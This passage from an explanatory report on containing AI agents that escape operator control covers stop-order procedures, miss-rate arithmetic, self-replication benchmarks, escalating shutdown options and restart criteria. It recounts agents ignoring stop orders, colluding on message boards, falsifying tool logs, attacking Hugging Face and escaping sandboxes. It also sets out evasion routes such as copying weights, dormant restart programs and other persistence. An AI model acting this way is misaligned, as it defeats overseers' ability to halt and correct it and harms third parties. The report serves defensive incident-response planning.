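A responder who posted a stop order on the board might not have stopped the agents. They used orders such as HOLD and VETO to coordinate, but didn't always obey them. By 13 July, after a case of mistaken identity, some had also begun to sign important messages cryptographically, so they might have detected a forged order.

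The broad numbers in these findings are fairly reliable because the messages survive, but the accounts of why agents acted are less so. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of their roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of which were millions of words or word fragments long. They found errors in its work and couldn't rule out that it had misled them, since agents running on the same model had joined the attack. They also didn't examine OpenAI's response, so the containment dates come from the company.

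The two August reports are hard to reconcile on whether agents' logs are reliable. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to falsify the record of tool use affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool results in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave them, though all were small tests. Until somebody explains the difference, a responder shouldn't rely on agents' transcripts alone to find out what is still running.

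### A procedure for stopping a group

The operator should block new agents before ending existing ones. Suppose staff can end 10 agents a minute, and every minute two in every 100 running agents start another. A group of 700 would start 14 new agents a minute, more than the staff can end, so it would grow. If the operator blocks new starts first, the same staff can end all 700 in 70 minutes.

**Responders should list everything that belongs to the group.** For the invoice agent, the list should include every process descended from the original task. The harness can keep this list automatically by giving each job a number and passing it to every sub-agent and script the job starts. Any process without a valid number should get no keys and no inference.

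An agent should also pass on the number when it buys work from another company's agent. If the manufacturer cancels job 4471, the address-checking company can then find and end whatever it started for that job, including anything it passed on to a third company. The contract has to require this, because the manufacturer can't see or stop those processes itself. Where agents hire each other freely, leaving out the number once can make everything further down the chain untraceable.

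Tracing which agents had started others would not have been enough to identify the group in July. OpenAI had launched the agents as separate runs, and possibly none of the 1,200 had started another. The evaluation and the message board connected them. The list should therefore also include every agent that has read or written on a shared channel, even if its task looks innocent. If the responder can't tell which agents have read the channel, the list should include every agent that could have.

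An agent's task can help responders decide which agents to check first. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of those discussed on the board.

To stop the agents from communicating, the responder should make their channel read-only and copy it before deleting anything, because the messages help to identify the group's members. The responder should then block reading too, or agents can continue to collect assignments and keys. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that agents exchanged through the repository. The agents also had other boards there and shared files on outside services, so closing the main board would not have isolated them. It is safer to block the agents from all shared storage and outside connections, then restore what legitimate work needs.

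Clearing the messages doesn't remove what a model has learned. The agents that created the new board on 8 July ran on a model that had trained while an earlier board was available. OpenAI also found that improvised communication between agents had earned rewards in training, which made it more likely to recur. A responder who reopens a cleaned system to the same model should expect the agents to try to communicate again.

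Stopping the whole group with one order is better than ending agents one at a time, which gives the rest time to adapt. In August, OpenAI planned to build tools that halt evaluations by type of work, type of agent or task. Its later Control Room can block all inference for a job by its identifier. The responder still has to choose how widely to apply the order. In July, stopping one run would have missed most of the agents, while stopping everything that used the main model would have interrupted unrelated research and still missed the agents on GPT-5.6 Sol. Stopping every run of the evaluation, on any model, was a sensible first measure. OpenAI widened the stop to whole families of models over the next few days.

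The responder should prepare the communication block and the stop order together and send them at nearly the same time. If the stop order takes several minutes to reach every agent, the communication block should go first.

**Responders should isolate agents that don't stop.** An agent may have crashed, lost its connection or ignored the order, and the responder may be unable to tell which. A useful rule from Sahoo limits military agents that are out of contact to reversible actions. A drone that has been cut off could return to a planned holding area, but could not start a new task or accept orders from other drones in its group. For software agents, the harness or the network has to enforce the rule.

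The responder must also freeze the isolated agent's unfinished work. Otherwise another agent may pick it up, as the teammate did in July.

The responder should look for signs that the agents have restarted, such as new processes carrying an old job number, new accounts, and messages in places where agents have communicated before. Agents kept coming to the July board after the attack, and a later group that found it adopted the practice of signing messages. Copies or programs on other companies' machines need separate measures.

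### How many agents a stop misses

Suppose a stop order reaches each of *n* agents with probability *p*, and that whether it reaches one agent has no bearing on whether it reaches another. The average number left running is

*n* × (1 − *p*)

and the chance that none is left is *p*ⁿ. For 700 agents and a 99% chance of reaching each one, the average is 700 × 0.01, or seven. The chance that none is left is 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 0.09%. A stop that works almost every time on a single agent will therefore almost certainly miss part of a large group. To have a 95% chance of leaving none, the order would have to reach each agent with a probability of about 99.993%.

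Repeating the order helps a great deal if the misses are independent. The chance of missing a given agent twice is then 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. After the second order, an average of 0.07 agents remain, and the chance that none remain rises to about 93%.

Failures to stop tend to come in groups. Agents on the same machines may all depend on one connection to the stop service, and if nobody has set it up, the stop order reaches none of them. Agents running on the same model may also respond in the same way to the same message. In the developer sessions described earlier, Qwen 3.8 27B ignored a plain request to stop about three times as often as it ignored stop orders overall. If a responder sent that plain request to 700 such agents, about 127 would continue, rather than the 43 expected from the overall rate. If agents can communicate, one that finds a way around a block can also tell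 the rest.

In each of the following examples, an average of seven out of 700 agents keep running after a stop order. The examples assume that any shared fault is still present when the responder repeats the order.

| Why the stop misses agents | Chance that none is left after one order | Chance that none is left after a second order |
|---|---|---|
| It has a separate 1% chance of missing each agent | 0.09% | 93% |
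| It has a 10% chance of missing one cluster of 70 agents | 90% | 90% |
| It has a 1% chance of failing for all 700 | 99% | 99% |

When a single fault can make a stop order fail for many agents at once, the order still usually stops all of them, so a few successful trials can make it look more reliable than it is. When it fails, many agents keep running, and sending the same order again achieves nothing. OpenAI's containment failed in this way when a shutdown meant to cover the whole model family missed a version, which OpenAI found on 29 July. The shutdown would also have missed any agents running on that version.

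A responder can reduce the risk that a stop order fails by following it with a measure that fails for different reasons. If the order has a 1% chance of reaching no agents and an independent network block also has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. But if both measures use the same list of agents, neither will reach an agent that is missing from it. Someone should therefore compare the list with a separate source, such as the inference servers' record of which agents are still sending requests.

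Even one agent left running can matter if it can reach others. The main message board began with one agent's request for help, and three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

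## Containing an agent that runs outside its operator's systems

The agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's servers, but the models behind them ran on OpenAI's. The agents couldn't decide on further actions without inference from OpenAI, which the company could still cut off. An operator would lose that control if an agent copied a model's weights to a rented, stolen or private machine and ran them there. The operator could still cancel the keys it had issued and warn others. Any other intervention would have to come from the companies that rent out the machine, carry its traffic and process its payments, or from a government.

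### How close models are to surviving on their own

An escaped copy has to obtain computing power and money, move its weights, start itself on a new machine and stay there. UK AISI tested these abilities separately in RepliBench, a 2025 set of 86 tasks. None of the five models posed a credible threat of replicating itself. The models could rent cloud machines and copy weights out of systems with simple protections, but they struggled with the identity checks that companies run on new customers and with setting up copies that would last.

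Failure on these tasks is more informative than success, because a model that can't do one of the necessary steps probably can't replicate, while a model that can do every step may still fail to combine them. Success might also overstate a model's ability because UK AISI simulated outside services such as payment processors where it could, and a real company might be harder to deceive.

Models have improved since then. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) includes simplified tests of AI copying itself between machines, and Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes fast gains. In May 2026, Palisade Research reported that Claude Opus 4.6 broke into test computers, copied model weights onto them and started working replicas in 81% of attempts, compared with 33% for GPT-5.4.

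Copying therefore looks like a much smaller obstacle than it did in 2025. But these results don't show that a replica could get past identity checks or keep running for months while people tried to remove it.

### Models that nobody can recall

Developers who publish a model's weights can't withdraw them afterwards. When Hugging Face's staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines in July 2026, its developer had no way to stop them. Somani and colleagues warn that people can use and modify such models with little oversight, which makes early signs of trouble harder to detect.

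A model's size affects how easily a copy can go undetected. A model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each. Compressed to half a byte each, it needs about 13.5 gigabytes and fits on one powerful graphics card in a home computer. Copying the uncompressed file over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about seven minutes.

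Copying a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take more than two hours over the same connection, so its developer has a better chance of noticing. Running it also requires a server with several expensive chips, which fewer companies rent out. The largest private models are therefore harder to steal and to hide. A smaller published model is less capable but doesn't have to be stolen.

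Deleting one copy of a published model does little, because anyone can download another. Responders have to target the running agent's machines, accounts, money and connections.

### What outside parties can take away

| Party | What it can remove | What would defeat the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | The machines the agent rents | Copies at other hosts, or a hijacked account that looks like an ordinary customer's |
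| Bank or payment firm | Money for the next bill | Prepaid credit, stolen machines or digital currency held outside any bank |
| Email, telephone or storage provider | Accounts the agent uses to register elsewhere or leave messages | Accounts with another provider |
| Network operator | Traffic to and from the agent's address | A relay through another address, or work that needs no connection |
| Owner of a hijacked machine | The machine itself | The owner not knowing about the intruder |
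| State | Any of these within its territory, if the law allows | Machines abroad, or an order that arrives too late |

The host can do the most to contain the agent, but it first has to recognise it. A developer whose weights have leaked can send hosts a fingerprint, a short number calculated from the contents of the file, to identify exact copies. But changing or compressing the weights changes the fingerprint, and a host usually can't read a customer's encrypted disks. Reports from victims are likely to be more useful, because they give the host an address and a time to look up.

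Hosts can also make it harder to open an account. The RepliBench results suggest identity checks were a barrier to the models of 2025. An agent might still pay a person to pass the check for it, or deceive them into doing so, as GPT-4 did with the CAPTCHA.

Cutting off an agent's money works slowly. If the agent has paid a host $500 in advance for a machine that costs $3 an hour, freezing its bank account leaves the machine running for almost seven more days. The freeze prevents the agent from renting a second machine, though, so it is worth requesting at the same time as the suspension.

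A network block takes effect sooner but leaves the agent running. It is probably best for the host to suspend the machine with its memory intact, and then for responders to search that memory for the addresses of other copies before the agent's remaining accounts lapse.

### The self-exfiltration window

Gruetzemacher sorts agents that work against human control by how capable they are and how deeply they have established themselves in other systems. A weak agent that has barely established itself is a "nuisance rogue", which can do harm but is not hard to contain. A swarm of fairly weak agents spread across cloud servers and household devices is hard to eradicate because of its size. The worst case is a highly capable, deeply established agent, which may control money or physical assets and may have prepared for attempts to contain it.

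The "self-exfiltration window" is the period just after a capable agent becomes independent of its operator, before it has set up spare machines or spread its copies. During this period, the agent still depends on a few computers that people can identify.

To see why those first days matter, suppose the number of copies doubles every day and hosts have an independent 99% chance of removing each one.

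| Time since the first copy started | Copies running | Chance that hosts remove them all |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 1 | 99% |
| 5 days | 32 | 72% |
| 10 days | 1,024 | 0.003% |

Real copies are unlikely to spread so steadily, because each needs a machine and most machines cost money. But even if they spread much more slowly, a delay means that responders have to search many hosts instead of sending a request to one.

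Acting early also costs little when the suspicion is wrong. If wrongly suspending a customer's machine costs $2,000, and a suspension that works 99% of the time would avert $1 million of harm, the threshold calculation used earlier justifies suspending the machine when the probability that it is running a copy of the agent is just over 0.2%. An operator that suspects a copy has left its systems should therefore tell hosts without waiting to confirm it.

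Nobody may notice the agent while there is still time to contain it. In July 2026, AISI's agent acted for up to three days before an alert, on machines that the institute itself controlled. At the growth rate in the table, there would be eight copies after three days.

### From one data centre to the power supply

If responders do not contain the agent in time, they may need to interrupt services that many other people use. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI system would need to operate worldwide, roughly in order of the damage from shutting each down: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production and power.

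| Class | Measures | Damage from the measures | Evidence and authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems, up to disrupting one data centre | Local | The developer can act without outside help |
| 1 | Shutting down computing clusters or cloud regions, cutting parts of the network, disabling robots | Severe economic losses, and supply-chain shocks if the disruption lasts for days | Confirmation that the agent depends on systems the authorities can reach |
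| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Catastrophic, with billions of people at risk of losing medical care, food or water | Extremely high confidence and the highest political approval, when humans are about to lose control of their future |

An incident in a low class can still be harmful. Gruetzemacher gives the example of an agent in a data centre that spreads malware through many previously unknown software flaws. Its operator could easily shut the agent down, but the malware would still be in circulation.

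He proposes that responders use a class of measures only when the harm from an incident is about as large as the damage those measures would cause. This is a useful starting point, but the threshold is too low when responders are unsure. If they are 50% confident that the threat is real, and a shutdown has a 50% chance of working, the harm must be more than four times the damage from the shutdown to justify it.

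The step from class 0 to class 1 is also very large. Gruetzemacher expects that an incident too big for one data centre will usually involve many copies, so that restricting only two or three would seldom help. But if five hosts each have one copy on a rented machine, they can suspend those accounts, which is less disruptive than closing a single data centre. Responders should try coordinated, narrow measures like these before anyone considers closing a cloud region.

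Class 1 measures may also fail to stop the agent. An agent that has spread to household devices would keep running after the loss of the big data centres, and that loss might deprive its victims of services they need to defend themselves.

### Options with worldwide reach

In a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers three measures that the United States could conceivably take alone and at short notice against an AI system that has spread around the world and threatens large numbers of people. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, although he expects these would usually be better if the targets are known.

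The first measure is to fight the system with other AI. One proposed tool, "digital vermin", would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the hostile system needs. Another, a "hunter/killer AI", would find the system and remove it. The hunter could have whole data centres to run on while its opponent had to find machines wherever it could, but to win it might have to be as free of restrictions as its opponent. It could then become a second system that nobody controls. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two measures, but they are speculative. Gruetzemacher would use them mainly after containment, to remove what is left, because they don't immediately cut off the infrastructure the system needs.

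Shutting down the internet could keep copies of the agent from spreading or coordinating, but there is no central off switch. The companies that run the main international networks could stop announcing routes to one another, but most of them are probably outside the United States, and nearly all would have to act at once.

Shutting down the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, looks more feasible. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups wouldn't fail until about a day later. An AI system could also use the numerical addresses directly, which most people couldn't do.

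Physical disconnection would be harder still. Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchange points, and more than 600 undersea cables are active or planned. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables would disrupt a large majority of traffic, but satellites and private links would remain. Any of these shutdowns would interrupt finance, public safety and the control of essential services. It would also leave all copies of the agent running, and people would have to find them without the internet. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, points out that a partial shutdown could still disrupt the AI system, although copies would probably continue to spread.

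The last measure is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, producing electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. A pulse can reach 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre conductor. But a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside to a tenth, and many data centres may have similar protection. Each detonation would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations.

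The pulses might do more harm to the power grid, which people would need in order to respond to whatever survives, than to the computers inside buildings. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the detonations for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulses may not be viable, and that none of the three measures is likely to be reliable. The smaller measures therefore need preparation, because the largest ones can't be counted on as a backup.

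### What governments lacked in 2025

In a RAND study, Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and AI companies' safety frameworks differed on how to escalate. The researchers warned that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. They recommended that governments track computing resources better and consider requiring companies to report incidents.

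*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour crisis exercises in which a total of 50 people played senior US national security officials. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the story, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out and were spreading worldwide.

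The players favoured incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted a forceful response and preparations against further moves, for example around Taiwan. If an AI agent had acted alone, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks. They also identified measures that made sense in either case, including isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of essential services.

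The players also wanted to shut down the machines most at risk, but they didn't know which machines those were or whether the government could shut them down. Companies own most of the systems, and some of the robots come from abroad. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as the scenario assumed.

Smith and colleagues wrote the scenario to explore a loss of control, so it is not evidence of how likely one is. About two-thirds of the players were analysts. Smith and colleagues recorded what players asked for but did not test whether it would work. The confusion over attribution is still credible, because Hugging Face and OpenAI experienced a small-scale version of it in July 2026.

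### Objections to drastic measures

Some people think the danger is too remote to justify this planning. The House of Lords Library wrote in January 2026 that experts agreed AI systems couldn't yet undermine human control, but disagreed about when, if ever, this would become a significant risk. OpenAI needed nine days to contain agents on its own systems during that summer's incidents, which weakens the claim that AI couldn't yet undermine human control but doesn't show that an agent could survive without its operator's servers. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that many catastrophic scenarios depend on capabilities nobody has yet demonstrated, and that evidence for one step in a scenario isn't evidence for the rest.

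This is a good reason not to build a system for switching off a country's power, but a much weaker objection to a list of emergency contacts at cloud hosts, which is cheap and would also help against ordinary criminals.

False alarms are a more serious problem for the largest measures. If an automatic system had a one-in-1,000 chance each day of wrongly ordering a national shutdown, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown over ten years would be about 97%. Human approval reduces that risk, but Gruetzemacher acknowledges that officials may be unable to get high-confidence evidence quickly. They could have to choose between acting on poor evidence and acting too late.

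Governments could also misuse the powers. Egypt's government cut off nearly all internet access in the country for several days in 2011, during mass protests. A law written for escaped AI could give another government a better excuse for a shutdown like that, especially if the government could keep its evidence secret, as the US government did with its order on Fable 5. Players in two of the RAND exercises raised security and civil rights concerns about putting shutdown switches in networked products. The law could set short time limits, require court review, and limit the power to named machines and accounts.

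To reduce the harm these measures cause, Gruetzemacher suggests making society better able to withstand them, starting with food supplies, then medicines and backup power. The same idea works on a small scale. If a hospital can work from paper records for two days, a network operator can disconnect it to remove an intruder without endangering patients. Halving the harm from a shutdown also limits the damage from a false alarm and, in the threshold calculation, halves the probability needed to justify the shutdown, so officials can act earlier.

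He also recommends measures to keep AI systems from becoming unstoppable. Robots could have hardware that requires regular authorisation from people, and power stations could have physical shutdown controls that software cannot override. He thinks these measures might also deter a capable system from trying to take control. That is speculative, since it assumes the system would weigh its chances of success, but the measures would be useful even without this deterrent effect.

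Resilience doesn't prevent abuse and may make it more likely, because a government that can cut off a region without much harm has less reason to hesitate. The legal limits therefore need to be in place before the shutdown becomes easy.

### Acting across borders

An agent can rent machines in several countries within an hour, but a court order usually applies only in the country that issued it. Gruetzemacher argues that no country could manage a widely distributed incident without cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty, and he lists the lack of a plan for this as one of his framework's limitations. Vermeer finds the global options weak and similarly concludes that governments would have to rely on fast local and national action that they had coordinated beforehand.

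In September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, which could help with the problem that divided the players in RAND's exercises. If an attack appears to come from Chinese machines, China could use the channel to say that it has lost control of an agent, or that the machines belong to victims. The United States would still have to decide whether to believe this. A message with details that US officials could check, like those in the hospital's first report to an operator, would be more persuasive than a denial.

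Governments may hesitate to share details of an escaped model because these could reveal what a company has built. They may also suspect that a request to search a data centre is a cover for espionage. They could avoid some of these problems by agreeing in advance on a short first message that lists the machines to isolate and leaves out how the model works. They would also need to decide who can order a hosting provider to suspend an account at night, since a channel between governments can't do this itself.

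China has some of the institutions it would need to contain an agent running outside its operator's systems. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) cites the country's emergency-management system, which has had a single framework since the early 2000s. An AI safety framework from TC260, a Chinese standards committee, identifies loss of control as a threat and calls for agreed guidelines on catastrophic risks.

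The Centre for AI Safety has proposed going further with a "symmetric international off switch", which would let countries quickly shut down AI systems that had escaped human control. The House of Lords Library's summary doesn't explain how it would work. If countries could halt machines in one another's territory, they would have to trust one another never to use the switch in a dispute. A switch that halted only a country's own machines would be easier to accept, but an agent could survive in any country that was slow to use it.

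## Confirming that the agent has stopped and deciding when to restart

After the manufacturer's officer has blocked the payments and the host has suspended the machine, a status page may show the invoice agent as "stopped". This may mean only that the model has stopped producing output. A script could still be running, the agent's keys could still work, or a scheduled job could start the agent again on Monday. The officer needs separate evidence to rule out each of these before telling the bank that the danger is over.

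### Four meanings of "stopped"

| Claim | Records that support it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No new output | The inference provider's log of requests it served and refused | A script the agent wrote is still running |
| No running process | The host's list of machines and processes, and network data showing no traffic from them | Someone or something else can use the agent's keys |
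| No remaining access | The key issuers' lists of cancelled keys, and refusals in the logs of the systems that used to accept them | A scheduled job can request a new key |
| No remaining persistence | A comparison of each system with a version from before the incident | The agent left something in a system that nobody has searched |

A system such as OpenAI's Control Room supports only the first claim, and only for the inference engines connected to it. The Insider, a Russian-language news outlet, reports that OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside Control Room. Other operators could do something similar by comparing their list of approved jobs with what their machines are running.

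The issuer's list isn't enough by itself to confirm the third claim, because the bank may keep accepting a cancelled token until it expires. The officer can confirm the claim by sending each service a harmless request with the old key and checking that the service refuses it.

Few responders can establish all four claims alone. The hospital can show that an intruding agent has no access to its systems and left nothing in them, but it has to ask the host whether a process is still running and the model provider whether the model is still producing output. If an operator writes that its agent "has stopped", the hospital should ask which of the four claims the operator has checked, and how.

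### How much silence proves

Suppose that an agent that was still active would do something visible in any given hour with probability 0.2, whatever it did in the other hours. The chance that it would stay silent for *n* hours is

(1 − 0.2)ⁿ

For 24 hours this is 0.8²⁴, or about 0.5%. The chance that the agent is still active also depends on how likely that was before the silence began. If the responder had put that chance at 10%, 24 hours of silence lowers it to about 0.05%.

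The figure of 0.2 is usually a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. It also has to account for actions the monitors miss. If they cover only half of what the agent does, the chance of a visible action falls to roughly 0.1 an hour.

| Chance of a visible action in an hour | Chance that an active agent is silent for 24 hours | Silence needed to bring that chance below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 21 hours |
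| 0.1 | 8% | 44 hours |
| 0.01 | 79% | 19 days |

The calculation fails if the agent may be waiting, which can happen even if it isn't trying to hide. An invoice agent has nothing to do on a weekend when no invoices arrive, and a job it scheduled for the first of the month will do nothing until then. Suppose the responder's original 10% consisted of an 8% chance that the agent was active at the rate of 0.2 per hour and a 2% chance that it was waiting. The chance that the agent is still there is about 2.2% after 24 silent hours, nearly all of it from the possibility that it is waiting, and remains about 2.2% after ten silent days.

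Responders therefore have to take away the agent's means of acting, and not assume it has stopped because it is quiet. Cancelling its keys also helps them find programs they have forgotten. If one of these presents a cancelled key, the service refuses it and records the attempt, so the responder learns that something is still running before it has done any harm. Responders should set an alert for such refusals. The agencies' October guidance also asks operators to preserve rejected actions and tool calls as evidence, according to the National Law Review.

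### Removing the threat as well as containing it

Gruetzemacher divides the response to a loss of control into containment and "threat neutralization". Containment stops an AI system from operating freely but may not destroy it. Neutralisation removes whatever would let it resume. He separates them because the system can resume if responders lift containment before neutralising the threat. OpenAI experienced this on a small scale in July 2026, when its agents had a new message board a day after the company restarted the evaluations.

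After an accidental incident, neutralising the agent may only require correcting the rule that caused a feedback loop. But an agent that is working against the responders may have prepared to restart once they relax. In Gruetzemacher's example, the agent has split its weights among many household devices and left behind a small program that reads the news. When reports suggest that the authorities are lifting restrictions, the program sends a prewritten prompt and the model starts again.

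This example is hypothetical. Gruetzemacher accepts that a model spread over household devices might run extremely slowly, and the agent would also need credentials for many of those devices. But a scheduled job that tries an old key once a week works on the same principle and takes very little skill to set up, so responders should look for such jobs even after ordinary incidents.

Gruetzemacher's surest method is to leave some of the containment in place indefinitely or to replace the equipment. He doubts that a society would do this with its networks, but it can be easy for a single agent. The manufacturer can discard the rented machine, start a new one and permanently bar the agent from adding payees. Where replacement is impractical, he suggests restarting systems in a "safe mode" for diagnosis and keeping them there until people have verified that the threat is gone. Recovery can begin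 during containment, so the hospital doesn't have to wait for a complete search before moving urgent work to clean machines.

### Cleaning up

The operator should copy the evidence before rebuilding anything. The National Law Review lists model weights, intermediate checkpoints (versions saved during training), the environments the agent worked in, and time-stamped logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. Preserved weights can still be run, so the operator should keep them where no inference server can load them. Some of this material may include personal data or be due for deletion. Green advises companies to reconcile this preservation guidance with their retention and privacy rules before an incident.

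Next, the operator should cancel every credential the agent could have used. If the agent opened a file containing 40 keys and the logs show it using three, the operator should still cancel all 40, because the agent may have stored copies elsewhere. The operator should issue replacements only after rebuilding the affected systems. Otherwise, a program the agent left behind may read the new keys.

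Rebuilding means starting again from verified versions of the model weights, the harness, the tool settings and the packaged software the agent ran in. The latest backup may not be safe. At the AI Security Institute, the unwanted activity began on 25 July and the alert came on 28 July, so a backup from 27 July could have contained something the agent left. The operator should choose a version from before the first unwanted action and check it against a fingerprint stored where the agent could not reach it. The operator should treat the agent's own notes with the same care, because they survive a restart.

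The search for persistence has to extend to systems that the operator isn't rebuilding. The Mitiga executive in TechRadar recommends looking for:

- new applications that have permission to use an existing account
- software packages the agent has published
- changes to code repositories
- webhooks, which send a message automatically when a chosen event occurs
- notes left for other agents

Published packages can spread the problem quickly. In one of the summer's incidents, a security company and 14 other systems installed a malicious package, and rebuilding the developer's own machines would not have removed it from them.

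The operator then has to reverse the agent's effects or compensate for them. In the payments case, the bank is holding a batch that contains ten wrong payments and 60 genuine ones. The officer should work from the bank's list to remove the ten, then ask the bank to release the rest. The manufacturer can ask for the €99,000 that has already settled back and pay any late fees that suppliers charge. It can't undo the agent's disclosure of data, so it has to tell the people affected and help them limit the harm.

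An incident during training needs further care because the model may have learned from it. The agencies call for "training-safe recovery", which must neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect next time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model is easier to monitor if it writes out its intention to cheat. If a developer penalised the model for writing this down, it might learn to leave it out and keep cheating.

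During the investigation, people should verify the key facts, and any AI model that cross-checks them should come from a different family than the agent. Wijk and colleagues didn't fully meet the second condition when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the July transcripts.

### The restart test in the federal guidance

Before agents run again, the agencies want the operator to show that its monitors, logs, lists of permitted network destinations, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms all work. They also want it to patch or report the weaknesses the agent used, and to verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions. Clubic, a French technology site, notes that, depending on how serious the incident was, similar agents may have to stay paused while the operator improves its safeguards.

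Operators can replay an incident in two ways, and OpenAI has used both. It fed a recording of the July attack to its new monitoring system, which raised an alert at a point in the recording about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that this was more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI also took the model for long tasks that it had paused earlier, recreated a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, and let it work through them again under the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

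Tests on a recording are repeatable and give comparable results, but a recorded agent can't react to the new safeguards. A live agent that met a new barrier might try another route. A fresh run lets the agent react, but a single run without the unwanted behaviour is weak evidence, because the agent may behave differently the next time. If the agent would repeat the behaviour in one run out of ten, a single run would look clean 90% of the time, while thirty runs would all look clean only about 4% of the time.

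The last condition is that people decide to restart the agent. According to The Vanguard USA, an operator should resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk, and it should document the decision and the risk it is accepting. "Satisfied" is a vague standard, but a written record can make it more precise. For example, the manufacturer's finance director could sign a statement that the agent may pay up to €50,000 a day, that the company might lose a full day's payments before anyone noticed, and that this is acceptable until a review in March. If the agent misbehaves again, investigators can check whether the company had knowingly accepted the risk of that loss.

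A company can also be too slow to restart. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that when nobody can observe why an AI system makes its decisions, an organisation may fail to grasp how far an incident extends and suspend far more than it needs to. Restarting in stages reduces the harm from restarting too early or too late. The invoice agent could first read invoices and draft payments, then pay existing suppliers under a daily limit, and regain its other permissions later. Anthropic likewise restored access to Fable 5 in stages.

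OpenAI took this approach after the July attack. It assessed research jobs individually before letting them resume, and a significant number were still on hold in August because their environments didn't yet meet the new standards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company prioritized moving safety and alignment work into secured environments. OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold pending evidence from smaller ones.

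### OpenAI's pause in September

On 20 September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI escaped an environment that was supposed to have no internet access and reached another company's chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which OpenAI says led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

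OpenAI paused training and much of the other work in which its most capable models used tools. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. NDTV's syndicated report, *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, dates the breach to 2 September, but this is probably a misprint, since OpenAI says the pause that followed began on 20 September.

According to an OpenAI statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company had already replaced live internet access with an "offline world" of saved web pages when the model got out of it. The restart therefore depended on enforcing an existing rule better. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* gave a misleading impression of what had changed by reporting in October that the company had begun cutting off internet access during training.

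OpenAI looked for the remaining gaps by having teams of agents attack its research environments, using its models with the strongest hacking skills. It had kept some outside connections for logging, metrics and authentication, and the agents gained limited internet access through weaknesses in almost all of these services. They also escaped from virtual machines and found ways to communicate with agents they were meant to be isolated from. OpenAI says it repaired or reported what they found and tightened its network restrictions.

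The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding this from its monitors. This doesn't rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, or routes whose use the monitors would notice. The second kind is safe only if an alert reliably stops the run, and in September an alert had failed to do so.

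The federal guidance appeared on 16 October, too late for OpenAI to have followed it. It is still a fair standard for assessing what outsiders can find out about the restart.

| Condition in the guidance | What OpenAI has published |
|---|---|
| Monitors and logs work | The monitor flagged the September breach within 15 minutes, and OpenAI has since strengthened it |
| Network limits work | Its agents attacked them, and it repaired the weaknesses they found |
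| Shutdown mechanisms work | It says it improved them before restarting, but it announced Control Room only on 9 November |
| The new controls would have caught the incident | It reports a replay of the July attack, but not of the September breach |
| Leadership accepted the remaining risk | It describes safety reviews and a board committee that oversees them, but not who accepted which risk on 1 October |

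The evidence is strongest on the network limits and weakest on the shutdown mechanism, the part that had failed. OpenAI may well have tested an early version of Control Room before it restarted. It could settle the question by publishing the date and result of any such test.

OpenAI is also keeping part of its containment in place, much as Gruetzemacher suggests. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that training will stay offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and that the company hasn't said what those safeguards would be. Without a stated criterion, commercial pressure could easily determine when access returns. The company could commit to restoring access only after a specific test, such as a month in which its strongest models, given a fixed amount of computing power, attack the safeguards and none reaches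 the internet.

### What to report, to whom and how soon

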